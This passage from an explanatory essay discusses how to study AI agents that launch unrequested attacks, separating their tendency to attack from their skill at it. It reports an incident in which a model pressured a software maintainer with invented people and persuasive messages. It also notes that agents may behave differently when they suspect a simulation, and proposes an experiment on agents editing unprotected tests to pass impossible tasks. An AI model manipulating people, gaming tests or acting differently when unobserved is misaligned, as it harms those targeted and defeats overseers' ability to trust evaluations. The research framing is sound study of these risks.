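Researchers could count unrequested attacks without putting anyone at risk by using a full simulation with no access to the real internet. But the number of completed attacks would depend on both how likely a model is to attempt an attack and how good it is at attacking.

This would make a difference between two models hard to interpret. Suppose an older and a newer model both attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but the older one succeeds in only a fifth of its attempts while the newer one nearly always succeeds. The older model would complete attacks in 6% of runs and the newer one in almost 30%. Greater skill would have made an existing tendency more dangerous, much as the redirection claim predicts. If the newer model had instead made more attempts, its training might have made it more inclined to attack. Telling these explanations apart would require counting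 failed attempts as well.

An agent may also behave differently if it suspects that nothing in a simulation is real. Shooting people in a video game doesn't make someone more likely to shoot anyone in the street, but it is unclear how far the same is true of AI agents.

### Would a specialised system have done the same?

The incidents do illustrate what general ability adds. To put pressure on the software maintainer, Mythos 5 had to find out who the maintainer was, invent plausible people and write persuasive messages, as well as write code. The agents at OpenAI assigned work to one another, recruited volunteers and settled on rules for sharing equipment. Finding a weakness in a program doesn't require these skills, but general models have them, and the models in these incidents used them.

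However, neither the incidents nor the laboratory experiments compare a general system with a specialised one on the same task. Giving AISI's challenge to an ordinary program that scans software for weaknesses would only confirm that a narrow system has fewer ways to misbehave.

A more useful experiment would test whether breadth makes unintended goals more common. Researchers could train a general model and a model that knows only about code on the same programming tasks, with the same rewards, until they were equally good at them. They could then give both models some impossible tasks and leave the automatic tests unprotected. Both would be able to edit the tests, so a lack of skill would not explain any difference in how often they did it. If they cheated equally often, breadth would give a system more ways to pursue a proxy without making it more likely to have one. If the general model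 cheated less, perhaps because it better understood what people wanted, generality would protect against some unintended goals as well as serve others.
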